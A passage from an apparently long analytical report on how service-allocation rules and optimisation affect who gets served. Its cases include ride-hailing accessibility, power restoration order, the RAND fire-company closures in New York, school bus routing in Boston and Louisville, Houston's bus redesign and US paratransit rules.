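| Lyft's accessible rides that arrived within 10 minutes | 52.0% | 92.4% |
| Accessible vehicles | 339 (January) | Over 7,600 (October) |

Without a comparison city, these figures can't prove that the rule caused the improvement. They also seem to include only completed rides, whereas the 2018 audit included failed requests. But the number of accessible vehicles grew more than twentyfold, which would be surprising without some pressure from the city. A better matching program could not have achieved this alone, because it can only send vehicles that exist. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission planned to raise the minimum to 90% within 10 minutes from March 2025.

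Some difference in waiting times remains. The New York Evening Mail reported that wheelchair users wait twice as long as other passengers. Uber disputed this, saying that drivers often have to help the passenger board and secure the wheelchair before starting the trip in the app, which can affect the recorded wait.

Drivers' choices can also create gaps in service that the matching software was not designed to produce. In September 2025 the US Justice Department sued Uber for discriminating against disabled passengers, alleging that some drivers refuse to take them, including people with service dogs or folding wheelchairs. If so, a program that counted each match between a car and a passenger as a success would miss these refusals. In March 2026 a judge declined to dismiss the case and held that Uber could not avoid it at that stage by blaming its drivers.

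*Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) found that Chicago drivers who concentrated on the airport or downtown earned substantially more than those who served outlying neighbourhoods. One group on the South Side earned as little as $12.74 an hour in 2023. The study suggests that matching rules or regional fares are the likely cause. Whatever the cause, lower pay gives drivers a reason to avoid outlying neighbourhoods, so passengers there could wait longer even if the software treated every request alike.

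### The order of power restoration

Electricity companies are more open than ride-hailing companies about their priorities. After a storm, they usually repair critical infrastructure first, then restore supply to commercial and industrial customers, and then make the repairs that reconnect the most households soonest. Human dispatchers make many of these decisions, but the last step is close to maximising a service rate.

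The rule can reduce the total time households spend without power. Suppose a crew has two repairs to make, each taking two hours. One restores 1,000 homes and the other restores 50. Households spend a total of 2,200 hours without power if the crew does the larger repair first, and 4,100 if it does the smaller one first. But under this rule, the 50 homes come last after every storm. *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026) makes the general point that a plan can restore a large total load without sharing the burden fairly.

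Ganz, Duan and Ji (2023), in *Socioeconomic vulnerability and differential impact of severe weather-induced power outages*, studied eight hurricanes that hit 588 counties in the south-eastern United States between 2017 and 2020. They measured how long each county took to go from the worst of its outage to having 95% of customers connected. Their measure of socioeconomic vulnerability ranks counties on factors such as poverty, education and health insurance. A county ten percentile points higher in this ranking had power cuts about 6.1% longer, or nearly three extra hours on average. Rankings based on race, housing or household composition had no clear effect.

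Ganz and colleagues controlled for the peak number of customers without power, wind speed, flood risk, population, land area, utility type, and differences between states and storms. Restoring the most households first should favour dense places, and denser counties did get power back sooner. But because the model includes population and land area, low density at the county level doesn't explain the remaining gap. Density may still matter within counties, where a poor rural district could wait much longer than the county town. The gap was statistically clear in only two of the eight storms when each was analysed separately.

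A larger study casts doubt on restoration order as the main cause. In *Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally*, Lim, Román-Palacios and colleagues (2026) used satellite images of lights at night to detect power cuts in 30 hurricanes from 2012 to 2024. They compared census tracts, which are much smaller than counties. A tract ten percentile points higher in a ranking based on minority population and limited English was about 3.5 percentage points more likely to lose power. Adjusting for tree cover and paved surfaces reduced the difference to 0.7 points.

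The order of repairs can't affect who loses power. Lim and colleagues did find slower recovery in tracts with more mobile homes, crowded housing and households without cars, but the difference was small, at 0.42 percentage points of recovery after 30 days. The difference in recovery by minority population was not statistically clear. The satellite also detects street and shop lighting rather than the supply to each home, so it may miss a house that still has no power after the lights on its street return.

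The two studies differ on which communities fare worst. Ganz and colleagues found a gap by socioeconomic status but none by race, while Lim and colleagues found that tracts with higher socioeconomic vulnerability were slightly less likely to lose power, other things equal. *Association of social vulnerability factors with power outage burden in Washington state* covers 2018 to 2021 in a state without hurricanes. Its results differ from both, and it contrasts them with those of studies that link lower socioeconomic status to longer power cuts.

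The clearest sign that the restoration rule itself matters comes from Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017. According to *Satellite-based assessment of electricity restoration efforts in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, crews restored power to densely populated areas first. Households restored in the first stage earned almost twice as much as those restored in the second or third. But in the municipalities of Camuy, Luquillo and Mayagüez, the same rule helped low-income residents, because they lived closer to the urban core or in multi-family buildings. The results for the simulated metro lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam also depended on where poor people live.

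### Places outside the service area

A company can also exclude a neighbourhood before its software makes decisions about individual orders. According to ABC News' *Lawsuit*, Bloomberg reported in 2016 that Black residents of cities such as Atlanta and Chicago were about half as likely as white residents to live where Amazon offered same-day delivery. The comparison doesn't show why Amazon chose those boundaries.

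In December 2024, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued Amazon over its service to two ZIP codes with about 48,000 members of Prime, the company's paid subscription. The D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8* alleges that Amazon had secretly excluded these areas from its fastest deliveries since 2022 while charging members the full price. According to Washingtonian (2024), data in the suit show that the share of Prime packages arriving there within two days fell from nearly 75% before the change to 25% in 2023, while the share for the whole city rose.

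The two areas are mostly Black, but driver safety may explain the slower deliveries. Washington Examiner's *Amazon sued for excluding DC wards from Prime benefits* (2024) cites a company source who said drivers there had been victims of carjackings and armed robberies. The attorney general accepts that Amazon may act to protect its workers but objects that it did not tell customers. Amazon says it shows delivery dates at checkout and since 2022 has delivered nearly 1.5 million items to the two ZIP codes within two days. If safety is the reason, the slower deliveries came from a deliberate restriction, and adding an equity term to the routing software would change little unless Amazon also lifted the restriction or found a safer way to deliver.

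Driverless taxis also operate within limited areas. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows that Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of the 3.9 million trips people requested from it in California in the last quarter of 2025. This service rate is high, but it doesn't count people who live outside the service area. Hawkins reported that in June 2025 Waymo expanded south of San Francisco to cities such as San Bruno and Millbrae, and in Los Angeles to neighbourhoods such as Echo Park and Ladera Heights. There seems to be no careful study yet of how the people inside these areas differ from those outside. Such a study should be possible, since CPUC requires companies with full deployment permits to report trips by ZIP code and census tract.

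Wheelchair users can be left out even inside the boundary. The National Council on Disability's *NCD letter to DOT OCR on WAV ground transportation* (2026) reports that no robotaxi company offers a wheelchair-accessible driverless car, and that none of the companies it interviewed planned to build one. John Morris, who runs a travel website for wheelchair users, told the council in August 2025 that Waymo provides an accessible van with a human driver in San Francisco. In Atlanta, where Morris could find no wheelchair taxis either, Waymo offered only its inaccessible driverless cars. Wheelchair users in Atlanta who know this have no reason to request a ride, so Waymo's fulfilment rate there would not fall.

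## Planning histories: New York fire companies and school buses in two cities

Public agencies sometimes leave a fuller record than private companies do, including the formula, the instructions to the analysts and the later complaints. In New York, Boston and Louisville, Kentucky, readers can use this record to trace a goal from the officials' request to the plan, and sometimes to see where it was left out.

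### Equal travel times in New York

In 1968 New York's mayor, John Lindsay, brought in the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with a background in military analysis, to study city services. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) reports that alarms to the fire department rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while firefighting resources hardly changed. Some fire companies, each a crew with its own engine or ladder truck, answered more than 8,000 alarms a year. Kolesar was an analyst on the RAND project.

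The main question was how many companies each part of the city needed. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, describe the formula that the analysts used to estimate travel time:

*T* = *k*√(*A* / (*C* − *U*))

Here *T* is the average travel time in a district, *A* is its area, *C* is the number of companies stationed there, *U* is the number out on other calls, and *k* is a constant that depends on truck speed. Each extra company saves less time than the one before.

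The analysts also sorted the city into seven hazard classes, ranging from valuable commercial districts to areas of one- and two-storey wooden houses. They compared travel times only within a class. If trucks reached fires sooner in one district than in others of its class, the department could close a company there. The analysts wrote, in a passage quoted by Thomson (2012), that response time would remain "as good as or better than other regions of the same hazard".

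In November 1972 the New York City Fire Department disbanded six of its 375 companies and permanently moved seven. In the busiest areas, it also began sending fewer companies to alarms that seemed less serious. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues, 1975) reports that the changes saved more than $5 million a year, reduced workloads and distributed companies more equitably.

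### Why the busiest district could lose a company

The dispute centres on the word "equitably". Suppose two crowded districts have the same area and hazard class, but one has more companies because it has more fires. In each district, the average travel time is 6/√*n* minutes when *n* companies are available.

| | Busy district | Quiet district |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 4 |
| Fires a year | 900 | 100 |
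| Travel time now | 2.00 minutes | 3.00 minutes |
| Travel time after one closure | 2.12 minutes | 3.46 minutes |
| Added travel time over a year | 109 minutes | 46 minutes |

If the department has to close one company, a rule that evens out travel times will close one in the busy district. A rule that minimises total travel time to fires will close one in the quiet district, because that adds less than half as much delay over the year. Both rules lead to a closure in the same district only if the busy district has fewer than about 380 fires a year.

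In New York, equalising travel times took fire companies from the areas with the most fires, which were often the poorest. This reverses the usual pattern, in which a planner that counts only the total neglects poor districts and an equity term helps them. The rule is still reasonable to defend, because a family in the quiet district waits a minute longer when its home is on fire, and closing a company there would widen the gap.

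Comparing only similar areas partly protected crowded districts from losing companies. Suppose the city also has a district of small houses, equal in area, with two companies and a travel time of 4.24 minutes. Equalising travel times across the whole city would give each district five of the 15 companies, so the busy district would lose four. Equalising them only within each class of district would leave the two crowded districts with six or seven companies each, so the busy district would lose two or three to the quieter crowded district and none to the district of small houses.

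How well this worked depended on the classes. Wallace and Wallace object that East Flatbush, Astoria and Riverdale shared a class despite large differences in housing and population density. They also point out that two wealthy areas, Greenwich Village and Chelsea–Murray Hill, were in the commercial class, although their buildings resembled those of residential areas such as Inwood. Such a mistake could shelter a wealthy area, because the model would never compare its fire service with that of poorer areas that had similar buildings.

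The formula allowed for companies that were out on calls, but Wallace and Wallace argue that the analysts underestimated their number. The model assumed that two engines went to each alarm, while the standard was three until late 1974. If three of the busy district's nine companies are out on average but the model assumes two, it predicts a travel time of 2.27 minutes instead of 2.45, and the district looks better served than it is. The actual error may have been smaller, because the department began sending fewer companies to many alarms in these areas in 1972.

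An average also doesn't show how slow responses are on the worst evenings. When several fires are burning and six of the nine companies are out at once, the travel time rises to 3.46 minutes.

### Travel time as a proxy for fire damage

The city wanted to save lives and buildings, and the analysts knew that travel time was a proxy for both. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discusses using internal measures such as travel time in place of final results. The 1975 article that Thomson quotes presumes that faster responses reduce losses, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". Wallace and Wallace describe an internal memo from about 1972 in which Ignall asked what a minute of response time was worth and proposed comparing distances with damage records.

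Some evidence supported the proxy. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* analyses 115,000 building fires in New York from 1968 to 1970. In nine of the ten cases it examined, the estimated share of fires that were serious when the first company arrived rose with the distance that company had to travel. Even so, a minute's delay may matter much more in a crowded tenement than in a brick house.

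The formula also counted only the time to reach the alarm box on the street. According to Wallace and Wallace, it could take another two to ten minutes to get water on the fire, and longer in poor, overcrowded neighbourhoods. Suppose crews need six more minutes in the busy district and three in the quiet one. The full delay is then eight minutes in the busy district and six in the quiet one, even though the busy district's travel time is shorter. A planner that equalised the full delay would move companies towards the busy district, while equalising travel time would move them away from it.

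### Did the closures cause the fires?

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace have campaigned against the closures since the 1970s. They argue that the cuts triggered an epidemic of fires and abandoned buildings that destroyed much of the housing in the South Bronx and other poor areas. But they also date the start of the spreading fires to 1968, four years before the first closures, so the closures could at most have made the epidemic worse.

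Joe Flood's book *The Fires* focuses on the fire chief, John O'Hagan. *The Fires Next Time*, a sympathetic review in New Politics, describes the book as an account of how a few officials who could have stopped the fires watched the city burn. According to a hostile summary by Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, a member of the chief's family, Flood argues that O'Hagan relied on faulty RAND studies to please politicians and the property industry, and to punish people who had crossed him.

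Wolfe, in *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies*, objects that Flood cites no internal document or statement from O'Hagan that explains any of these decisions. She also disputes the extent of the losses. Flood discusses 12 backup companies that the department removed from busy firehouses. Wolfe says it disbanded only seven and moved the other five within the same boroughs, all but one within a mile.

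Wolfe also counts ten companies gained and five lost in the Bronx between 1965 and 1977. This doesn't refute the critics, because the count starts before a 1968 labour arbitration that, according to Wallace and Wallace, forced the city to open 16 companies in poor neighbourhoods. The Bronx could have gained companies over the whole period and still have lost some when it needed them most.

The fire statistics are also hard to interpret. In Wolfe's figures, building fires in the Bronx fell from 13,738 in 1975 to 10,054 in 1978, although Wallace and Wallace say that the companies closed before 1975 never reopened. Fires may have fallen because the Bronx lost about 303,000 residents between 1970 and 1980 and many of its most vulnerable buildings had already burned or stood empty, so the decline does not show that the closures did little harm.

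The analysts defended their work. In *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980), Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues complained that the Wallaces had been repeating the same allegations for more than three years, now in a comment on a paper that barely mentioned New York. Green and Kolesar credit the models' strong analytic basis with helping the city to defeat lawsuits over the closures. In *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation* (2012), Kolesar treats the project as a success and identifies technical and non-technical reasons for its high impact. The critics agree that the impact was high but think it was harmful, so the city's use of the models cannot settle the argument.

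### The model, the budget and the politicians

The model was only one influence on the closures, although Wallace and Wallace call it the sole basis for the 1972 changes. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) describes the recent changes as based only partly on its analysis, and Wolfe says RAND was not present when the department made its decisions.

Most of the closures came later, when the city was running out of money. By 1974 the mayor's office was asking for more closures, and the department used the models to look for those that would do the least damage. Green and Kolesar count 24 company locations closed by 1978, and ten of those companies were permanently disbanded. The models affected which neighbourhoods lost a company, but the mayor's office decided to make the cuts.

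From 1975 the department also used a model that compared individual firehouses. It estimated the travel time to every alarm box before and after a closure and accounted for how often people had used each box. According to Wallace and Wallace, the department still used the older model to choose which districts would lose companies, then used the new one to pick the firehouse. Within a district, the new model could protect the streets with the most alarms, but it could not correct a poor choice of district.

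Politics had a separate effect. Green and Kolesar acknowledge that some of the other considerations were "overtly political". According to Wallace and Wallace, racially mixed neighbourhoods that were becoming wealthier had the influence to fight the closures and hire experts, and most of the companies that reopened were in these neighbourhoods. To separate the effect of politics from the model's, a historian would need the model's original list of closures and a record of how officials changed it.

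Politics also limited what the analysts could propose. They noticed that the same number of companies was on duty all day, although fires and false alarms peaked in the evening. More crews in the evening and fewer in the early morning might have improved protection at the same cost. The firefighters' union defeated every version of this idea, so the department could close firehouses more easily than it could change working hours.

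Kenneth Rider, another member of the team, developed a model that made the choice between efficiency and equality explicit. One number sets the balance between a low average travel time for the whole city and equal travel times across regions. RAND's *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* (1974) notes that the model allocates companies to regions but can't evaluate specific locations.

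Wallace and Wallace also see a deliberate policy behind the closures, which they link to "planned shrinkage", the idea that a city should withdraw services from declining neighbourhoods. Roger Starr, the city's housing administrator, openly promoted the idea in 1976. But a rule that equalises travel times would take companies from the busiest districts even if everyone who used it wanted to protect those districts, so the pattern of closures alone can't show what the officials intended.

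A similar pattern appeared decades later. Thomson maps six companies that the city closed in 2003 and another 20 that it planned to close in 2011. Twenty-one of these 26 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. In census tracts with more than the average number of serious fires, 22% of residents lived in poverty, compared with 14% elsewhere. According to Thomson, the city puts companies where fires are common, which shortens response times there, and later treats the short response times as a reason to close those companies.

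### Start times in Boston

In Boston, a planner included equity and health, but the plan still failed. In 2017, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote a program to draw the city's school bus routes, which reduced the fleet by about 7%. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin explain the method in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019). The program first finds several possible sets of routes for each school, then chooses one set per school so that buses can be reused at other schools. The best routes for one school may be a poor choice overall if they end too late or too far from the next school.

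Start times limit how often a bus can be reused. Three schools that need ten buses each need 30 in total if they all start at 8:00. If they start far enough apart, ten buses can serve all three, but one school has to start first and another last.

The district therefore asked for a second plan that would change the start times themselves. This plan aimed to reduce costs and to improve equity and student health, since sleep research suggests that early starts are especially bad for teenagers. It would have raised the share of secondary students starting after 8:00 from 27% to 94%.

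Other schools would have had to start earlier to keep the buses in use, and some young children would have started at 7:15. Parents protested, and the district withdrew the plan in December 2017, within weeks of announcing it.

The plan's objective included goals that many people in Boston supported, but they did not necessarily accept how it traded one goal against another. A parent might favour more sleep for teenagers and still object to waking a six-year-old before dawn. The plan would also have changed the times at most schools at once, and families had arranged jobs, childcare and after-school activities around the old ones. Even a fairer timetable would have disrupted many of these arrangements. Limiting how many schools could change in one year might have made the plan easier to accept, but with smaller gains.

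The protest does not show that most families preferred the old timetable. Families about to lose a convenient start time have a clear reason to attend a meeting, while a teenager who would gain an hour of sleep may not know about it. The old timetable also had early starts and disadvantaged some families, but nobody had to announce those drawbacks that year.

Some of the same researchers later worked with San Francisco's school district and changed how officials used the program. Delarue, Lian and Martin describe the project in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. Their program was fast enough for officials to try many timetables, see the cost of each and add new requirements as they thought of them. In August 2021 the district changed the schedules of all 133 schools and saved more than $5 million a year on transport.

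This suggests that officials find it easier to defend a timetable if they have seen the alternatives and helped to shape it. But San Francisco differed from Boston in other ways. A California law was about to require most middle and high schools to start later, so the district had to change many start times anyway. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the success came from the new process.

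### Louisville's first day of school

On August 9, 2023, the first day of the school year in Louisville, the last children got home near 10 p.m. The district, Jefferson County Public Schools, then closed its schools for more than a week. It had just reorganised its bus routes because it was short of drivers. Its contractor, AlphaRoute, had planned for 567 buses, while the district had run 770 routes in 2021–22.

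The district later commissioned an audit, Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program*, which shows how some of the goals were dropped. The district told AlphaRoute that its main objective was greater efficiency that would also improve students' experience, through later starts for older students, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute proposed in writing to reduce the number of buses and move some start times. Prismatic objects that this ignored crowding and long rides.

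The two sides also exchanged a list of settings. The question marks in the district's answers are in the original, and Prismatic takes them as a sign that the official who answered did not know the current figures.

| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's later note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | 60 seconds? | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each student | 10 seconds? | 5 seconds |
| Time at a school before the next run | Probably 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |
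| Arrival before the morning bell | 15–20 minutes? | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before the afternoon bell | Ideally 15–20 minutes | 0 minutes |

All these changes made it easier to find a plan with few buses, but they also made the plan harder for drivers to keep to. Suppose a run has 15 stops and 45 students. Stopping and loading take 22.5 minutes by the district's figures and a little over 11 by AlphaRoute's. If the district's figures were right, a bus scheduled with AlphaRoute's would fall about 11 minutes behind on each run and be about 34 minutes late by the end of its third, even without accidents or traffic jams.

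The shorter times also affected goals unrelated to punctuality. Students who depend on school breakfast can't collect and eat it in the cafeteria if their bus arrives five minutes before the bell.

### How far the missing slack explains the failure

The pattern of delays fits the idea that lateness built up from run to run. Of the arrivals that the buses' satellite trackers recorded on August 9, 68% were late. The share was 45% at schools that started at 7:40, 74% at those that started at 8:40 and 82% at those that started at 9:40. Prismatic warns that the tracking system may have recorded some buses as late by mistake, but thinks this is unlikely to explain all the delays.

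Buses were still running late long after the first day. In January 2024, Prismatic's staff watched morning arrivals at 12 schools, and at ten of them at least one bus came after the start of school. Drivers had had months to learn their routes by then, so confusion on the first morning can't be the only cause. Buses also ran late under the old system. In the auditors' survey, 77% of principals said that some buses were usually not ready at dismissal in the previous year, and 95% said so under the new plan.

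Slack explains less of the lateness at the earliest schools. A bus on its first run can't be late because of an earlier run, yet almost half of the recorded arrivals for the 7:40 start were late. Of the 408 buses in that group, 91 served two or three schools with the same start time, so some had already stopped at another school. The other late buses must have had too little time for a single run, or drivers who did not know the way. Some drivers received route sheets of more than 30 pages, instead of the usual 12 or so, without directions to the first stop.

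More slack would also have required more drivers, unless the district saved drivers elsewhere, perhaps by counting who actually rode the bus. AlphaRoute seems to have planned for every student entitled to a seat, because the district did not give it estimates of likely riders. Seats held for students who always travel by car take up capacity that other routes could use. Anne Arundel County in Maryland, which has a similar number of eligible students and a larger area, counted its riders before it redesigned its timetable. It runs 519 buses with three start times, while Louisville needed 564 afternoon buses with nine. Prismatic notes that the two districts are not completely comparable.

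The extra start times did little to reduce the number of buses. Six of the nine start times covered only 33 schools in total, and Prismatic found just 17 buses that used the extra times to serve schools with four or five different start times in one morning. For the other buses, the extra times shortened the gap between schools without adding a useful run.

Some of the plan's drawbacks did not show up in the number of buses. In December 2023 the fleet drove 45% more miles than in December 2022, over the same number of school days. AlphaRoute had stopped requiring buses to follow matching routes in the morning and afternoon, a change it said would save 10% of the fleet. Prismatic lists that change as one likely cause of the extra driving, along with less use of the depots where students had changed buses.

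### Children the plan left out

AlphaRoute's list of questions did not cover special-needs transport, although loading a student in a wheelchair takes much longer. The finished plan lacked stops for special education students at five schools. In several other cases, it did not account for equipment that the students' education plans required by law. The omission of special-needs transport from the questions led directly to a loss of disability access, at least until staff corrected the routes.

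The plan also allowed some dangerous walks. To reach a stop in a car park, two students had to cross Bardstown Road, a large road with no crosswalk at that point. A limit on walking distance can't rule this out, because a short walk can still cross four lanes of traffic. One principal reported that on the first day a bus left 40 children half a mile from their daycare centre. *Implementation*, a chapter in a textbook on urban operations research, lists the difficulty of specifying all constraints in advance among the lessons of its own case studies.

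AlphaRoute blames much of the disruption on changes made after it delivered the plan. It says that someone added 5,000 stops without updating the travel times or the runs that followed. The total number of stops rose 15%, from 33,363 to 38,389, or four or five extra stops per bus each morning. At two minutes each, these would have delayed a bus by about nine minutes.

Prismatic replies that the district had to add many of these stops because the plan had left students out. Two schools were almost entirely missing, as were about 1,500 students who had permission to stay at their old schools after the boundaries changed. Prismatic's estimates for six kinds of correction add up to 5,018 stops, almost the whole increase. That total is probably too high, because it counts separate morning and afternoon stops for each of those 1,500 students, some of whom could have shared stops. Neither AlphaRoute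 nor the district could say exactly why each stop was added.

AlphaRoute may still be right that the extra stops made the buses late. But if most of those stops served children the plan had missed, 567 buses were never enough for the whole district, and the plan looked efficient partly because it did not carry everyone.

### Three reforms on one morning

Prismatic puts only part of the blame on the routes. The district introduced three reforms on the same day: families in West Louisville could choose a school close to home, most schools had new start times, and the buses had new routes. The district had considered changing the times at a few schools a year earlier, which would have served as a test, but chose a single large launch instead.

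Managers also had little time to correct mistakes. The district had expected most of the routes in March, but AlphaRoute delivered the first version on July 10 and the final one about a week later. The district had largely excluded its own transport department from the planning. The staff who managed the bus depots quickly found problems when they saw the routes, and worked 35 days in a row trying to fix them.

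Several days before school started, the officials in charge had a report listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. Unlike the automated planner, they could have delayed the launch, but they went ahead.

AlphaRoute contests the findings and says that it used no artificial intelligence. Whether it did makes little difference to the cause of the delays, because any method that searches for the smallest number of buses, whether a learning program or an older mathematical method, will use up whatever time the settings allow. The failure came from tight settings, missing students and a rushed launch, and the evidence doesn't show how many hours of delay each added.

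### What would settle the disputes

Case histories often show what people asked for and what they knew. In Louisville, for example, the exchange of settings shows that the margins shrank before any buses ran. Dates can also rule out some explanations, such as the claim that closing fire companies started New York's fires.

The three US cases are much weaker evidence of how often such failures happen. A district whose new routes work well has little reason to commission an audit of its first day of school, so published cases probably overrepresent failures, and these three can't correct for that.

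These histories also rarely show what would have happened otherwise, though some comparisons may still be possible. A researcher with the Louisville data could run AlphaRoute's original routes through a simulator with measured loading times, then add the 5,000 stops to see how much difference they made. In New York, fire records could show whether damage rose faster near companies that closed than near companies that the model ranked almost as low but the city kept. Such a study would need the rankings from before the politicians changed them, and it would have to separate the effect of the closures from the effect of sending fewer trucks, a policy that began in the same month.

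## Legal standards and public choices about who is served

In most cities, a board of elected or appointed members decides what goals the bus service should serve, and the law rules out some plans the board might otherwise accept.

### A budget for each goal

In Human Transit's *Abundant Access* (2013), Jarrett Walker leaves the choice between ridership and coverage to elected boards because it has no technical answer. Rojc (2015), in *Strategies for Maximizing Transit Ridership*, reports that Walker compares an agency that maximises ridership to a business, which chooses its markets and feels no duty to spend heavily on a few customers; a government may feel that duty.

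Walker's firm encourages cities to state their choice as a percentage. Human Transit gives the example of an agency that puts 60% of its service into ridership and 40% into coverage. A planner with 100 buses could place 60 where they attract the most riders and 40 so that as many people as possible live near a stop. A weighted sum would require the agency to say how many riders a covered household is worth, but the percentage split does not. However, the split fixes only how the agency divides its resources. If the cost of running a bus rises 25% and the budget stays the same, the coverage share buys a fifth less service, and a district can lose its only route without any change in policy.

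### Houston's new network

Houston's transit agency, METRO, made this choice openly. Its board decided to devote about 80% of bus service to ridership and 20% to coverage. The old network's split was closer to 55% and 45%. In August 2015, METRO changed nearly every bus route in a single day. Human planners, including Walker, drew the new routes, so Houston is evidence about choosing a goal, not about software.

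Bus ridership at first grew much less than forecast. Eno Center for Transportation's *Houston has a shiny, new bus network* gives an expected increase of about 20%, or 15 million trips a year on top of 75 million. According to Texas Tribune figures repeated by Streets.mn (2019), average monthly bus ridership was 3.3% higher in the ten months from September 2015 than in the ten months before.

Streets.mn warns that the season may have affected the result. The later period includes September and October, while the earlier one includes July and August, when schools are closed for much of the time. If September and October were normally about 17% busier than July and August, the comparison would show a 3.3% rise even if the new network had attracted no new riders. That would be a large seasonal difference, so the season probably explains only part of the increase. Bus ridership was also falling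 in many US cities at the time, which makes even a small rise more encouraging.

Figures on access to the new network are hard to reconcile. Streetsblog LA's *Houston Just Rebuilt Its Bus System From Scratch* (2015) reports that 73% of bus riders were expected to have access to frequent service. NACTO's *METRO Bus Network Redesign, Houston*, from an association of city transport agencies, says about 95% of the city's population lives within a quarter mile of such service. Bus riders usually live closer to good routes than other residents, so the second figure looks too high and may include infrequent routes. Neither figure measures access to opportunities, since a frequent bus nearby may not go where someone works.

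NACTO also reports that less than half a percent of existing riders ended up more than a quarter of a mile from any service. If those riders travelled as often as everyone else, they made up to about 1,000 trips on an average day, out of a yearly total of 75 million. The figure leaves out riders who kept a stop but whose buses came less often, and people who had never had a bus.

Once the map showed who would lose service, the board mostly kept its goal but spent more to soften the effects. After critics objected that poor residents of the north-east were losing too much service, the board raised the budget for local routes by 4%, or about $12 million, according to Texas Tribune's *Texas transit agencies eye bus changes* (2016). If all the new money had gone to coverage, the split would have moved from 80–20 to about 77–23. Houston METRO's *METRO Board Gives Transit Reimagining Plan Green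 Light* announced that the north-east would also get fixed routes instead of the "flex zones" in the original proposal.

### The case for ridership, and the reply

The writer Matthew Yglesias has urged American agencies to put ridership above their other goals, arguing that this is the only way to control costs. *Where Ridership-Only Service Design Comes Up Short* (Brasuell, 2023) summarises his argument and Walker's response.

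A ridership goal can also help more poor people than a coverage goal. Suppose an hour of bus service can carry either 40 people on a busy road, 12 of them poor, or 8 people in an outlying district, 6 of them poor. A larger share of the outlying riders are poor, but the bus on the busy road carries twice as many poor people. Fuller buses also bring in more fares, which help pay for more service.

The agency could then keep its promise to the outlying district by paying for taxis instead of running a nearly empty bus. If an hour of bus service costs $150 and a taxi ride costs $20, taxis are cheaper as long as fewer than eight people an hour want to travel. They also go to the door, which is better for someone who can't walk far.

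However, the 40 riders are an average, and an additional hour of service on a busy road usually attracts fewer. If it attracts 15 new riders and the same share are poor, four or five poor people gain a trip while six lose theirs. Passengers who already had a bus on the busy road wait less, but the six may have no bus at all. Streetsblog USA's *Jarrett Walker* (2013) calls the kind of service they would lose a lifeline.

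The taxi scheme gives the agency a reason to limit rides just when people start to rely on them, because each extra ride costs another $20, while a bus with eight passengers can take a ninth for almost nothing. A later council could also cancel the scheme after the bus service has ended.

How well a ridership goal serves poor people depends largely on where they live. In a city where they live along the main roads, a ridership goal already achieves much of what an equity goal would. Human Transit's *Houston's reimagined network* (2015) points to the "suburbanization of poverty", which leaves more vulnerable people in places where high-ridership buses don't work well.

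Walker's reply to Yglesias adds that ridership is hard to predict, as Houston's forecast illustrates. This matters for automated planning because the program can maximise only predicted ridership. By contrast, an agency can check a coverage promise on a map before the first bus runs.

### Rules for disabled passengers

US law requires a public agency that runs ordinary bus routes to provide *paratransit* as well, whatever its board prefers. Paratransit is usually a van that people book in advance if a disability keeps them from using the regular buses. eCFR's *Paratransit as a Complement to Fixed Route Service* requires the agency to accept a booking made the day before, offer a pickup within an hour of the requested time, and charge no more than twice the normal fare.

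Completing the trip is not enough. Section 37.131(f) forbids waiting lists, limits on how many trips a person may take, and any operating pattern that significantly limits the service. It gives three examples of such patterns:

- substantial numbers of significantly late pickups
- substantial numbers of denied or missed trips
- substantial numbers of excessively long trips

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 requests. One plan completes all of them but picks up 300 people more than an hour late. Another refuses ten requests and completes the other 990, nearly all on time. A planner that maximises the service rate must choose the first plan, which probably breaks the rule. The second might break it too if the refusals were part of a regular pattern.

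These limits have no numbers, so someone has to choose them before a program can use the limits as constraints. Corada's *Capacity Constraints* reproduces guidance on how to read them. Under that guidance, late pickups count as a violation only if there are many of them and the delays are long. In one city, around 30% of trips were between one and five hours late, which would break the rule. A few trips that late would not break it, nor would many trips that were a few minutes late. These examples leave a wide range between them, and a program that treats the most lenient reading as its limit will tend to run the service close to that limit.

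The regulation also excuses problems outside the agency's control, such as unexpected weather or traffic. The agency still has to plan for ordinary congestion, so a simulation with no bad days would be a poor test of compliance.

The obligation also depends on the bus map, because an agency must serve trips that start and end within three quarters of a mile of a fixed route, during the hours when that route runs. A straight route five miles long creates a paratransit area of about 9.3 square miles. If the agency removes an isolated route at the edge of town, it can also stop providing paratransit to disabled residents there. A reward that counts only bus riders leaves out this loss. Adding the cost of paratransit to the reward could strengthen the case for cutting the route, because the cut would then save money on both buses and paratransit. To protect these residents, the agency would have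 to give their trips a value in the reward or require the plan to keep at least the old paratransit area.

Paratransit only partly replaces a nearby stop. If merging two routes adds 400 metres to the walk, a person whose condition makes that walk impossible can qualify for paratransit. Someone who can manage it with pain does not, because the rules exclude conditions that only make the journey to the stop more difficult.

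### What the Title VI analysis compares

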